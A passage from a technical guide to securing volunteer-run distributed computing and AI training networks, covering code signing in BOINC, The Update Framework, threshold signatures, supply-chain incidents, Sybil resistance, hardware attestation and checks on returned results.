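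Repairing the program may not close this route. According to Debian's *crypt.cpp*, BOINC source code from version 7.4.23, a signature covers only a digest of the file's contents, not the version number or a date, so the signature on an old release stays valid. BOINC also lets a project tie a job to a particular version of a program. Suppose a project signed a program containing llama.cpp build b7800 and later replaced that build with b7824, which fixed the overflow in the tensor-size calculation. An intruder on the server could send hosts the old build with a model file that exploits the overflow, and every signature would be valid.

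The same source code shows that the digest is an MD5. Since 2004, researchers have been able to make two different files with the same MD5 digest. A code contributor who supplied a ready-made file could prepare a harmless version for the project to sign and a harmful version for which the same signature is valid. This doesn't help an attacker who can't influence what the project signs, because nobody has a practical way to make a new file that matches the digest of an existing one.

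The BOINC client's signature check has itself been faulty. NVD's *CVE-2009-0126* (2009) confirms that client versions 6.2.14 and 6.4.5 decrypted signatures without checking whether the decryption had worked. Lieskovsky (2009), in *CVE-2009-0126 boinc-client*, wrote that the client could accept a malformed signature as valid.

Both records describe signatures used for encrypted connections, but the error also affected code signing, because the source code checks program files with the same function. It is less clear whether anyone could have used the error to send malware. After a failed decryption, the client still compared the file's digest with whatever was in the memory set aside for the result. A forged program would pass only if that memory already held its digest, perhaps from an earlier check. Neither record mentions a real attack.

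BOINC's developers fixed the error on 12 January 2009, the day Lieskovsky reported it to Red Hat. The change, preserved in openSUSE's *bnc_465676.patch*, makes the client stop with an error if decryption fails. The Linux distribution Fedora released the fixed client 24 days later, on 5 February. Until then, keeping a project's key offline did not protect volunteers who had the faulty client. Developers can find such errors by giving the client malformed signatures and checking that it rejects them all.

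### The two fake Rosetta@home servers

The criminals behind the fake BOINC servers of 2024 didn't need any of these weaknesses. They ran their own project.

Two servers imitating Rosetta@home started in the same second on 15 June 2024. A project administrator had described the misuse on BOINC's forum by 26 June, and Huntress began seeing infections on 4 July. Fake browser updates ran a script that installed the BOINC client under names resembling Windows or Google components. According to Arctic Wolf's *Abusing BOINC*, a scheduled task started the client every 15 minutes, and an account file in the download made it join the fake project without asking anyone.

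The criminals had hidden one of the servers' statistics pages but left other lists of machines open. On 15 July, Huntress counted 8,453 machines attached to one server and 1,579 to the other. The total is 10,032, but the true number may be slightly lower if some machines appeared on both lists. The status pages showed that neither server had issued a task.

The machines may still have been harmed, since the same campaign installed AsyncRAT, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on some victims' machines. Huntress suggested that the criminals might sell access to the BOINC machines to others, including ransomware gangs. Neither company found out what the criminals intended, partly because security staff disconnected infected machines before anything else happened.

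Arctic Wolf concluded that the intrusions didn't involve a vulnerability in BOINC. The client's own signature was genuine, and the client would also have accepted any programs from the fake servers, because it would have checked their signatures with a key from the same server. The check shows only that a program comes from the project the client joined, whoever runs that project. An IBM article on volunteer computing raises the same concern, that participants may not know who the signer is.

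The client could check this for volunteers. It already downloads a list of current projects from BOINC's own server. If that list included each project's public key and carried the University of California's signature, the client could warn a volunteer who was about to join a look-alike. The signed list would also stop an intruder from giving new volunteers a false key. But it wouldn't have helped the victims of 2024, because the criminals were already running programs on the victims' computers and could have installed a client without the warning.

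Volunteers face a related risk if they use an *account manager*, a website that lets someone with many computers choose projects for all of them at once. Each client periodically checks the site and joins the projects selected there. Anyone who took over the site could attach all those computers to a new project with its own valid key, without breaking into an existing project's server. A volunteer with one or two machines can avoid this risk by joining projects directly.

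### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software updates. It is designed to limit the damage when attackers steal a key or take over a server. TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys. The thresholds and expiry times in this table are examples for a volunteer project.

| Role | What it signs | Example setting | What someone with only these keys could do |
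|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of every role's keys | Three of five offline keys, expires after a year | Replace all the other keys, and then approve anything |
| Targets | The name, length and digest of each file | Three of five offline keys, expires after three months | Approve a harmful file, but not announce it to hosts |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | One online key, expires after a week | Nothing without the timestamp key |
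| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | One online key, expires after a day | Hide new releases until the snapshot expires |

The host starts with a trusted copy of the root file, which normally comes with the installer. To look for an update, it first checks for a newer root file, then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order. For each one, it checks that enough of the right keys have signed, that the expiry date hasn't passed, and that the version number isn't lower than the last one it accepted. It then downloads the program, stopping at the length stated in the targets list, and checks that the program's digest matches the one listed there.

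An intruder on the project's server would find the snapshot and timestamp keys there, because the server needs them every day. The intruder could use those two keys to hide new releases from hosts, but only until the targets list expired. To send a new program, the intruder would also need three of the five targets keys, which are offline.

The version numbers prevent the attack with an old llama.cpp build. A host that has accepted version 17 of the targets list will reject version 16, even though its signatures are valid. A host that has never connected has no record of version 17, so an intruder with both online keys might still give it an older list that hasn't expired. That is a good reason to keep the expiry times short.

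Expiry also helps reveal when an attacker is blocking updates. If the timestamp expires after one day, the host can detect a problem by the next day and warn its owner. Without expiry, a host that kept receiving last month's files would have no sign that newer ones existed. The host's clock must be right, because a clock set back a month would make an expired file look current.

TUF also lets the targets role delegate part of its authority. The people who train the model could hold keys that are valid only for files in the weights folder, and another group could hold keys that are valid only for the standing instructions. TUF would then handle three of the four permissions. Requests, the fourth, are too frequent for TUF, so the gateway should continue to sign them separately.

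A host can't use TUF to check whether its first root file came from the real project. If the fake Rosetta@home servers had used TUF, they would have supplied their own root file and passed every check. TUF also doesn't protect against an operator who controls enough keys, or against a flaw in a properly signed program.

### Why three of five signatures are safer than one

A *threshold signature* rule requires a minimum number of valid signatures from a fixed group of keys. Under a three-of-five rule, five people each hold a key, and the host accepts a release if any three of them have signed it.

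Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and that the thefts are independent. A project with one key then has a 5% chance of losing control of its releases. With a three-of-five rule, the attacker needs three, four or five keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

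or about 0.12%. This is about 43 times lower than with one key.

A higher threshold makes theft less likely to succeed but makes it harder to release anything. The last column of the table assumes each key holder has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, for example because of illness or a lost key.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker has enough keys | Chance that the project can't sign |
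|---|---|---|
| One, from a single key | 5% | 10% |
| One of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys to sign is sensible for ordinary releases because both figures stay below 1%. Five keys that each work alone are worse than one key, because an attacker can target the most careless holder.

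The calculation fails if several keys share a weakness. If one person keeps three of the keys on the same laptop, stealing the laptop is enough. If five people use the same password manager or model of hardware key, a flaw in that product could expose all five keys. The holders should preferably work for different organisations and store their keys in different ways.

A shared build machine is a more common problem. Most volunteers run a compiled program, and the signers usually receive it from one machine that compiles the source code. An attacker who controls that machine can get all five signers to approve a malicious program without stealing any of their keys.

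Suppose the build machine also has a 5% chance of compromise. The total risk under the three-of-five rule is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the build machine, so raising the threshold to four or five would hardly reduce it. With a single signing key and the same build machine, the risk would be about 9.8%. The threshold still helps, but it now cuts the risk roughly in half instead of by a factor of 43.

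In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added a back door to its network-management product while the company's build system was compiling it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Each signer can then compile the program on their own computer and sign only if their file's digest matches the official one. An attacker would have to compromise three signers' computers instead of one build machine. If each signer's computer has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the risk falls back to about 0.12%.

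Many programs don't compile this way until their developers remove differences between builds. Compilers often record the build time or a folder name, and some process files in whatever order the disk lists them. GPU code is harder because some AI software compiles it on the host for the particular card, so the signers never see the result. The signers should also avoid getting their compiler from one shared container image, since a harmful compiler in that image would give them all the same harmful program.

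Reproducible builds show only that a program matches its source code. They don't help if the source is harmful, for instance because an attacker has become a trusted maintainer.

Nobody can check model weights in the same way. To reproduce them, a signer would have to repeat the training run with the same data in the same order, and small differences in how GPUs round numbers would probably change the result anyway. A signer can usually confirm only that the published file is the one the training system produced and that it passes the project's tests, both of which could be true of a poisoned model.

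A *public log* is a list of releases that anyone can read and that its operator can't alter unnoticed. The project adds the digest of each release to the log, and hosts refuse any release whose digest isn't there. The log is most useful against someone who controls the signing keys and tries to send a special version to a single volunteer while everyone else receives the ordinary program. The volunteer's host would refuse that version unless its digest were in the log, where anyone could see it.

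A host can confirm that a release is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log computes a digest for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those digests, and so on until a single top digest covers every entry. In a log of a million releases, the host needs only about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes, to confirm an entry. The log's operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so independent observers need to compare the top digests they receive.

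A log leaves evidence of a malicious release but doesn't block it, so someone has to check the log. A small project should at least notify each key holder of every new entry, so that they notice a release they didn't approve.

### The Bittensor package and later cases

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for running AI models and other services. Its users install a Python package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. In May 2024, attackers published a malicious version, 6.12.2, under the package's real name. When a user unlocked a wallet to transfer or invest money, this version sent the unlocked key to the attackers.

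The Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, said the risk applied to people who had downloaded that version between 22 and 29 May. The attackers waited until 2 July, then emptied wallets within minutes of one another. The foundation noticed unusual transfers after 19 minutes and stopped all transactions on the network 35 minutes after the thefts began. By then, the attackers had taken about $8 million.

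If the attackers used a stolen PyPI password, requiring each user's computer to check for three of five signatures would have stopped them, because the copy on PyPI would have lacked those signatures. If they changed the program before release, reproducible builds would have been more useful. A sandbox would have helped only users who kept their wallets outside it. Volunteers in a paid system should therefore keep the wallet on another device and give the host only an address for receiving payments.

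In December 2024, attackers took over the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. They used it to publish two releases containing a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The releases came from the project's real build system, so their public record of origin was valid. PyPI removed the first after roughly 12 hours. Two days later, the attackers published two more malicious releases with a stolen access key that the project hadn't cancelled. The added code wasn't in the library's public source, so anyone could have found it by compiling the source independently and comparing the result with the published release.

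In August 2025, researchers at GitLab found several packages on PyPI with names one or two letters away from Bittensor's. If a user installed one and tried to invest some of their tokens, it would send their whole balance to the attackers. As with the fake Rosetta@home servers, signatures on the real package didn't help people who had installed a fake one. A project can prevent most such mistakes by giving volunteers an installation file that lists the exact name, version and digest of every package.

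### How long to wait before installing an update

A host can also protect itself by waiting before installing a new release, so that other people have time to find problems. A one-day wait would have avoided the first malicious Ultralytics release. It would have done little against the Bittensor package, which nobody seems to have recognised as malicious until the thefts, more than a month later. Waiting works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. If every host waits, fewer people will notice a problem by running it, so the operator should install each release on its own machines first. Similarly, BOINC lets a project direct test jobs to its own computers.

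While it waits, the host should keep downloading the signed lists so that it can skip any release the operator withdraws.

Delaying an update is risky when it repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. A seven-day wait leaves every host exposed for that time and uses up the whole week that EGI SVG allowed for repairing the NVIDIA toolkit flaw. Hosts with open ports are in the most danger, since Vectoral's decoy servers received their first malicious request within five hours.

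A project can let urgent releases skip the wait, but it should require more signatures for them than for ordinary releases, such as four of five, because an attacker would mark a malicious release as urgent. In the example above, an attacker would have only a 0.003% chance of holding enough keys. The project would have an 8% chance of not finding enough signers, in which case it can ask hosts to pause until the ordinary release is ready. A pause request needs fewer signatures because a false one would only waste computing time.

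For a home PC, three days is a reasonable wait for ordinary releases of the project's own software. The wait shouldn't apply to security updates for the operating system, hypervisor or GPU driver, because the sandbox depends on them. Many projects don't offer TUF or a waiting period, but a volunteer can get part of the benefit manually. Agora's volunteers, for example, download its code from GitHub, where every version has its own digest. They can install a specific version, turn off automatic updates and wait a few days before moving to the next. If the project announces an urgent fix in the meantime, the volunteer can stop the workload and close its port until they install it.

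## Admitting participants and resisting fake identities

Signatures restrict who can change the software on a host, but not who can join the network and send data to the host. A project also has to decide whom to admit and work out whether two participants are the same person.

Most systems recognise a participant by a public key, and generating a new key takes almost no time. In *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025) generated keys on a laptop processor in about 1.35 microseconds each, or roughly 740,000 a second. In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses such keys to pose as many participants and gain influence. The fake participants can confirm each other's false results, outvote everyone else, or surround a host so that it communicates only with them.

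### Why a network can't count its own members

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur argued that without a central authority, a large open network can't prevent participants from creating fake identities. He considered two alternatives to a central authority and found that both fail.

The first way to resist fake identities is to give each newcomer a task that uses a whole machine, such as a hard puzzle. Someone whose computer is eight times as powerful as the weakest one the network accepts can still pass as eight participants. The tests must all take place at the same time, because otherwise one computer could pass them one after another under any number of names.

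The second is to let members vouch for newcomers. Suppose a network admits anyone with three vouchers. An attacker who gets three fake identities admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, the attacker may not need a powerful computer. In a network of 300 honest members, the attacker could present a different identity to each of 100 groups of three, and get three honest vouchers for each identity.

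Some systems depend on an authority without their designers noticing. A limit of one participant per internet address, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that changes to IPv6 could undermine such limits. A home with IPv6 usually has far more addresses than it could use, so a limit per address achieves little there.

The argument applies to strangers who meet only online. Twenty colleagues who know one another can exchange keys in person.

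### What an extra identity should cost

An operator can act as the authority by requiring something that is hard for one person to obtain many times. Each requirement excludes some honest people or makes them reveal something.

| Requirement | Cost of one more fake identity | Honest people it excludes | What participants reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an email address | A few minutes at most | Almost nobody | Very little |
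| Account with an identity document | A stolen or borrowed document | People without documents, or who need to stay anonymous | Legal name |
| Working hardware | Another GPU, bought or rented | Owners of older machines | Hardware and home address on the internet |
| Deposit | Money, which the attacker may get back | People without savings | Often a payment record |
| Earned reputation | Weeks of honest work | Newcomers, at first | A long record of activity |
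| Personal vouching | A member willing to vouch | People who know no members | Who knows whom |

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check documents by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority issuing the certificates must also discover lost or stolen identities and cancel them.

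Deposits favour the rich. At $50 per identity, 100 identities cost $5,000, which a criminal group may be able to afford more easily than a student can afford $50. Lin and Zhang reduce this problem by using a worker's unpaid earnings as the deposit. A worker caught cheating loses every payment still in the waiting period. If that period is seven days, a worker that completes 2,000 jobs a day would have about 14,000 payments at stake. A new worker has no unpaid earnings, so the market checks its first jobs much more often. In Lin and Zhang's example, a new worker has to deposit only about a ninth of one payment.

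Withholding earnings makes it unprofitable to cheat, lose an identity and start again with a new one. It doesn't deter someone who wants to damage the project and doesn't care about being paid, and unpaid projects can't use it.

Reputation and vouching are weak defenses if fake participants can provide them for each other. A project should base reputation on work it has checked itself and let each member vouch for only a few people a year. If one of those people turns out to be fake, the operator can look at the others the same member vouched for.

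For most volunteer projects, the best start is probably an ordinary account with a limit on the number of machines, plus a test that the hardware works. This excludes few people who could have contributed. Requiring identity documents is hard to justify for hosts that only do calculations, because a leak could hurt volunteers more than fake participants would.

### The fake GPUs on io.net

io.net sells computing time on GPUs that other people own, and it planned to reward those owners in its own cryptocurrency. In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* gives his explanation that people had invented GPUs to collect future rewards. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that some people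 sold virtual GPUs for this purpose, and that attackers used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear in the project's public list.

Both articles rely on Shadid's own post, which he published after critics questioned how many GPUs the network really had. The company had an interest in blaming attackers for wrong numbers, so the 1.8 million is best treated as its own estimate. Removing the fakes also affected real owners. Shadid described days of "cat and mouse", after which the GPU supply could remain lower until partners rejoined.

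io.net's page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly test in which each device solves a cryptographic puzzle. This shows that somebody has a working processor, but by Douceur's argument it counts processors correctly only if they all take the test at once. If a puzzle took one minute and io.net spread its tests over the hour, one GPU could answer for 60.

### Agora's admission service

Agora's central authority is a service that Pluralis calls the Authorizer. A machine contacts it when requesting to join, while waiting, and when renewing its credential. The operator can switch each of the Authorizer's four checks on or off and change the requirements during a run.

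**Capability.** The service can check whether a machine is fast enough. The 2026 run required a GPU with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis chose the network limits after tests in which machines with slower connections often failed to complete the averaging. The requirements make fake identities more expensive, provided that nobody can make one GPU look like several. Such a deception would be harder to keep up in Agora than on io.net in 2024, because trainers measure how quickly each machine returns real work.

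The service's integrity check, the least convincing of the four, is meant to confirm that the machine runs the official client without changes.

**Reachability.** The service can check that other peers can connect to the machine. This check excludes volunteers who keep their ports closed, which is the safer setting for a home PC.

Each machine must authenticate before joining, so the operator can later bar that machine or every machine under the same identity. Barring works only if a barred person can't easily open another account.

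One account can have several machines. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators for the run's 330 contributor nodes. Many of these nodes left at once around step 40,000, and the researchers mention one operator's decision to withdraw as a possible cause. Training recovered within a few thousand steps. Openly lending several machines is not dishonest, but a project that counts machines instead of people will overestimate how many independent participants it has.

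A machine that passes the checks waits in a queue, because every arrival forces the peers to reorganise their directory. While waiting, it downloads the current weights. During the run, 612 clients, counted by IP address, sent 3.33 million requests for about 60 places. Of these clients, 208 got in at least once. Their median wait was 5.8 hours, and a tenth of them waited two days or more.

The queue slows an attacker who wants many places quickly. A patient attacker could still fill it with fake identities and take places from honest volunteers, so a limit per person matters more. The service also chooses each machine's pipeline stage. Pluralis does this to balance the workload, but it makes it harder for an attacker to gather all their machines in one stage.

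On admission, the machine receives its credential, which contains its public key. Every participant already has the key needed to check the service's signature on it. When two peers connect, they check each other without contacting the service:

1. Each peer sends its credential.
2. Each checks the service's signature and the expiry time on the other's credential. This shows that the service admitted the holder of that key.
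3. Each signs its opening messages with its own private key. The messages include fresh data, so a recording of an earlier connection won't pass.
4. Each checks this signature with the public key in the other's credential. Someone who has merely copied a credential fails here, because they don't have the private key.

Training therefore continues through a short outage of the service, but a long outage would interrupt it because machines couldn't renew their credentials. The operator removes a participant by refusing the next renewal, though other peers may keep accepting the participant until the old credential expires. The service's private key needs as much protection as a code-signing key, since anyone who stole it could admit any number of fake participants.

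### Can the service recognise an altered client?

Avraham and colleagues say the service verifies that each machine runs a "legitimate, unmodified build of the client". They don't describe how, and they report no test against a client altered to deceive the service. Their only evidence is indirect and comes from the reasons for refusals. Almost all refusals occurred because the run was full or the request was malformed. Fewer than 0.5% had other causes, including outdated or modified clients, closed ports and invalid access tokens. The service probably turned away some modified clients, but perhaps only those whose owners hadn't tried to hide the changes.

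A machine's owner can make the client report whatever the service expects, as with a program that checks a sandbox's settings. For example, if the service asks for a digest of the client's files, an altered client can send the official digest. If the service asks for a digest that also covers a new random number, the altered client can calculate it from an untouched copy of the official files, which are public.

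Other rules in Agora have the same weakness. A worker that fails two of its last three averaging rounds should shut itself down, but its own software applies that rule. Each worker also counts the samples it has processed, and this count determines how much its weights affect the average. An altered client could ignore the shutdown rule and exaggerate its count. The integrity check still helps find old versions and accidental changes, but it shouldn't be a project's main defence against attackers.

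### What hardware attestation would add

With hardware attestation, the report comes from the processor instead of from software the owner can edit. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor records a digest of the machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key that depends on a secret built in at the factory. The admission service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the digest with that of the official client. An altered client would produce a different digest.

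In Lee and colleagues' proposed registration procedure, the protected virtual machine also generates a key pair and binds the public key to the report. Peers can then tell that later messages signed with that key come from the software the processor measured. For GPU work, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined check in which the GPU supplies its own report and releases its session keys only after both reports pass.

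Each processor also has a unique identifier, so a project could admit each one only once. However, different projects could recognise the same machine by its identifier, which would reduce privacy.

However, the owner of a machine can now forge these reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a recording device between a memory module and the rest of the computer, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor's memory encryption always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. By comparing these results, the researchers recovered the key used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports. They could then sign a report describing any software, from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran GPU work without protection.

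Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, a company whose network uses this technology. No software update can fix the encryption in existing processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that an older version of Intel's technology for consumer PCs, no longer in production, resisted this type of attack.

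*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, without opening the computer.

Cloud companies can keep strangers away from their servers, but in volunteer hosting the possible attacker owns the machine and can take as long as they like. The WireTap paper, which describes a similar attack on older Intel systems, advises networks not to let arbitrary people join as trusted nodes. Sakurai suggests that an organisation sign the identifiers of the processors it keeps in a guarded building. Checking this signature takes only about five milliseconds, but volunteers' home PCs wouldn't qualify.

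Attestation could limit the number of fake participants even after attestation keys are stolen. Sakurai explains that the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so every report forged with that key has the same identifier. A project that admits each processor only once would admit one fake participant per stolen key, although it could not trust that participant's report about its software.

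Most home volunteers can't use attestation because their hardware doesn't support it. More than half of Agora's contributor nodes used an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards without confidential computing. Attestation makes more sense for machines rented from a known data centre.

### How false directory entries can surround a host

A hostile participant can also attack the directory that peers use to find one another. Agora's directory is a distributed hash table that follows a common design called Kademlia. Every peer and every record has a long number as its identifier, and two identifiers are close if their first bits match. Each record is stored by the peers closest to it, normally the closest 20 in IPFS, a file-sharing network with the same design. To find a record, a host asks the closest peers it knows for even closer ones, and repeats this until it reaches the peers that have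 the record.

IPFS calculates a peer's identifier from its public key, so an attacker can generate keys until some of them fall near a target. Matching the target's first 25 bits takes about 2²⁶ attempts on average, and at the speed measured on the laptop this requires

2²⁶ × 1.35 microseconds ≈ 91 seconds.

In a network of about 13,000 peers, de Moura Netto and colleagues never saw an honest peer that close to any of their test targets.

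If hostile peers occupy all 20 places around a record, they receive every new copy of it and can deny having it. They can also surround a host by filling its list of known peers, so that all its searches begin with them and they can hide the honest peers. They still can't make the host accept an unsigned update, but they can keep it from learning about a new signed one, and they have more chances to send it malformed data.

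An attacker who knows how a defence works may be able to avoid it. One proposal for IPFS would send a record to more than the usual 20 peers if it detected a suspicious cluster of identifiers. de Moura Netto and colleagues could place an average of 14 hostile peers among the 20 without being detected. In their test, these peers answered each request with ten false records, and the IPFS software stopped searching once it had ten. After ten days, about 80% of searches for the target were failing.

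| Defence | How it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send each record to every peer within the distance where 20 honest ones should be | Hostile peers get copies but can't displace honest peers | More messages during an attack |
| Search along several paths that share no peers | One hostile peer can't end the whole search | The host must already know some honest peers |
| Limit the number of peers from one block of internet addresses | The attacker needs addresses in many networks | Honest peers at the same provider also count towards the limit |
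| Keep long-standing connections | New hostile peers can't easily replace known ones | No help to a host that has just joined |
| Accept only records signed by an admitted peer | Records about invented peers don't count | An admitted attacker can still sign records |

de Moura Netto and colleagues found that the first two defences together fully stopped their attack. IPFS already limits how many peers from one block of 65,536 addresses a host keeps in its list, but the limit doesn't apply during searches. It could also affect many honest peers, because a few cloud providers host more than 75% of IPFS nodes, as *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025) reports.

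Agora's best protection is that an attacker needs a credential for each hostile peer. This matters because each stage has a separate directory, and a middle stage had only about 15 workers, so even a few hostile ones would be a large share. The operator also runs a monitoring program that checks the directory against the admission records to find machines that nobody admitted or that are in the wrong stage. The program accepts training reports only if an authorised trainer has signed them.

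A project of this size could also publish a signed list of current peers for hosts to use when the directory seems wrong, but hosts would then depend more on the operator. Pluralis has so far preferred the shared directory for the sake of decentralisation, even though some directory operations took nine to ten times as long after contributors joined.

### Keeping sensitive roles for the operator

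No admission service will keep out every attacker, so an operator can also restrict what admitted participants do. Pluralis, for example, ran the first and last stages and the averaging only on its own machines.

Pluralis gives reliability as the reason for this restriction. If an averaging machine leaves partway through a round, every copy of the stage misses part of the average. The restriction also improves security. Each middle stage had four averaging machines, each averaging about a quarter of the weights. A hostile one could have sent false values for that quarter to every worker in the stage. A contributor who only sends weights has less control because the averaging machine combines them with everyone else's, but extreme values could still do damage.

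The drawback is that the run depended on one company, Pluralis. It operated 44 machines, with 8 in the first stage, 20 in the middle stages and 16 in the last. The first and last stages alone provided about 30% of the run's computing power and contained 12 of the model's 32 layers. Contributors had none of those layers, so they couldn't have continued the run if Pluralis had withdrawn. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis had machines in all seven stages, so it must have had the full weights, although the paper says that no single party ever possesses them.

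Some of this dependence may be temporary. A change to the model's design made the first stage of a smaller test model about as light as a middle one, which could allow contributors to run it. Averaging is harder to open to contributors, because one hostile machine can affect a whole stage. A project could begin by assigning averaging to a few universities or companies that it can identify. If those organisations also kept copies of the first and last stages, the run could continue without its original operator.

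## Detecting false results and poisoned training updates

An admitted participant can still return invented results or harmful training updates, and the operator has to detect them by examining the returned work. The operator can check an ordinary calculation by having someone else repeat it and comparing the answers. A training update is harder to check because honest participants who train on different text send different updates.

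### Running the same job twice

BOINC's server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, according to Anderson, the server sends out a third copy and keeps sending more until enough results match or it reaches a limit. This works well against faulty hardware and lone cheaters because they rarely produce the same wrong answer as another host.

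Hosts that collude can agree on a wrong answer beforehand. Suppose a share f of the hosts collude and the server picks hosts at random. The first two copies both go to colluders with probability f². Exactly one of the two goes to a colluder with probability 2f(1 − f), and the third copy then also goes to a colluder with probability f. The chance that the server accepts a false result is therefore

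f² + 2f²(1 − f) = f²(3 − 2f).

| Share of hosts that collude | False results accepted, two must match | Average copies per job | False results accepted, three must match | Average copies per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 0.9% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.3 | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.4 | 16.3% | 3.9 |

Extra copies help much less when many hosts collude, and each one takes more computing power. Domingues, Sousa and Silva (2007) report in *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* that the volunteer project Einstein@home went from three copies to two when its jobs became more demanding. Keeping f low matters more than adding copies, but an attacker can easily raise f with a Sybil attack.

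Two computers can also return different results without any cheating, because different processors and software libraries round numbers differently. BOINC lets a project accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. In some simulations, tiny differences grow until the final results have little in common, so BOINC can instead send all copies of a job to computers with the same type of processor and operating system.

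Language models have a similar problem because a small rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the output may then differ. An AI project can reduce false alarms by comparing hosts with the same GPU model and turning off random word choice, but this leaves fewer hosts to choose from. If only 20 hosts have a particular GPU and six of them collude, f is 30% for jobs sent to that group, even if the rest of the network is honest.

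Some jobs have an answer that is easy to guess. Most large numbers aren't prime, for example, so a host that always answers "not prime" will usually agree with an honest one. Anderson solves this by having the program also return intermediate values, which the host can't know without doing the calculation.

Checking every job by duplicating it at least halves a project's capacity. BOINC can avoid most of this loss with *adaptive replication*. The server counts how many results in a row from each host have passed the check. It keeps a separate count for each version of a program, since a computer may be reliable on its CPU but not on its GPU. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of the host's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. The average number of copies falls to little more than one per job.

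Anderson writes that checking hosts less often as they build a record of correct results keeps the error rate low, even with malicious volunteers. That is enough for a project that can tolerate a few wrong results among millions. However, a patient attacker could work honestly until the server rarely checks their results, then falsify an important one. A project that can't accept this risk should check every host at some minimum rate, including those with a perfect record.

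### Spot checks

In a *spot check*, the server gives a host a job whose answer the server already knows. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta has the server discard all the results a host has submitted if it fails a check, give those jobs to other hosts, and bar the failed host from returning where possible. If one job in ten is a check, the project does only about 11% more work than with no checks.

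Suppose the server checks a share q of the jobs at random, and a host cheats on a share s of them without knowing which ones are checked. The server catches the host on any one job with probability qs, so the host goes undetected through n jobs with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. The table uses q = 10% and n = 50.

| Share of jobs the host falsifies | Chance of surviving 50 jobs | False results accepted, on average |
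|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 36% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 78% | 1.8 |

Spot checks work very well against a host that always cheats. A host that cheats on 5% of its jobs will probably avoid being caught, and does more damage on average. The most damaging cheating rate in this example is about 20%. If 10% of hosts are malicious and all cheat at that rate, at most about 0.8% of accepted results are false, by Sarmenta's formula. Requiring two matching copies of each result instead would let through 2.8% and take about twice the computing work.

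Sarmenta also combined the methods. The server estimates how likely each result is to be correct, based on how many hosts agree on it and how many spot checks those hosts have passed. It has other hosts repeat the job until the estimate reaches a target. In simulations with 200 workers, 20% of them malicious, reaching an error rate of one in a million took about three times the work of a system with no checks. Sarmenta calculated that voting alone would take more than 32 times the work.

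Domingues and colleagues describe two practical weaknesses of spot checks. First, test jobs are often shorter than real ones or arrive separately, so a host can easily recognise them, do them honestly and falsify the rest. Second, a barred cheater can return with a new email address. In the example above, a host that submits one false result and leaves has a 90% chance of getting it accepted. The server can prevent this by holding back a new host's results until the host has passed several checks, so that a host gains nothing by leaving early.

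### Making cheating unprofitable

The Open Inference Market chooses which answers to check after workers have submitted them, so it needs no special test jobs. A random number published after submission determines the selection. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly target or spare a worker. An auditor then reruns the selected job.

Lin and Zhang calculate how many audits it takes to make cheating unprofitable. Let p be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit of a false answer exposes it, and E the unpaid earnings that a cheater forfeits. If cheating on one job gains the worker an amount g, it doesn't pay as long as

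p × d × E ≥ g.

Lin and Zhang assume that g equals the whole payment for the job, r. This is cautious, because a worker who profits from honest work must spend less than r on each job, and so can't save that much by cheating. A worker who completes λ jobs a day and waits W days for each payment has unpaid earnings of E = r × λ × W. Putting this into the inequality gives

p × λ ≥ 1 / (d × W).

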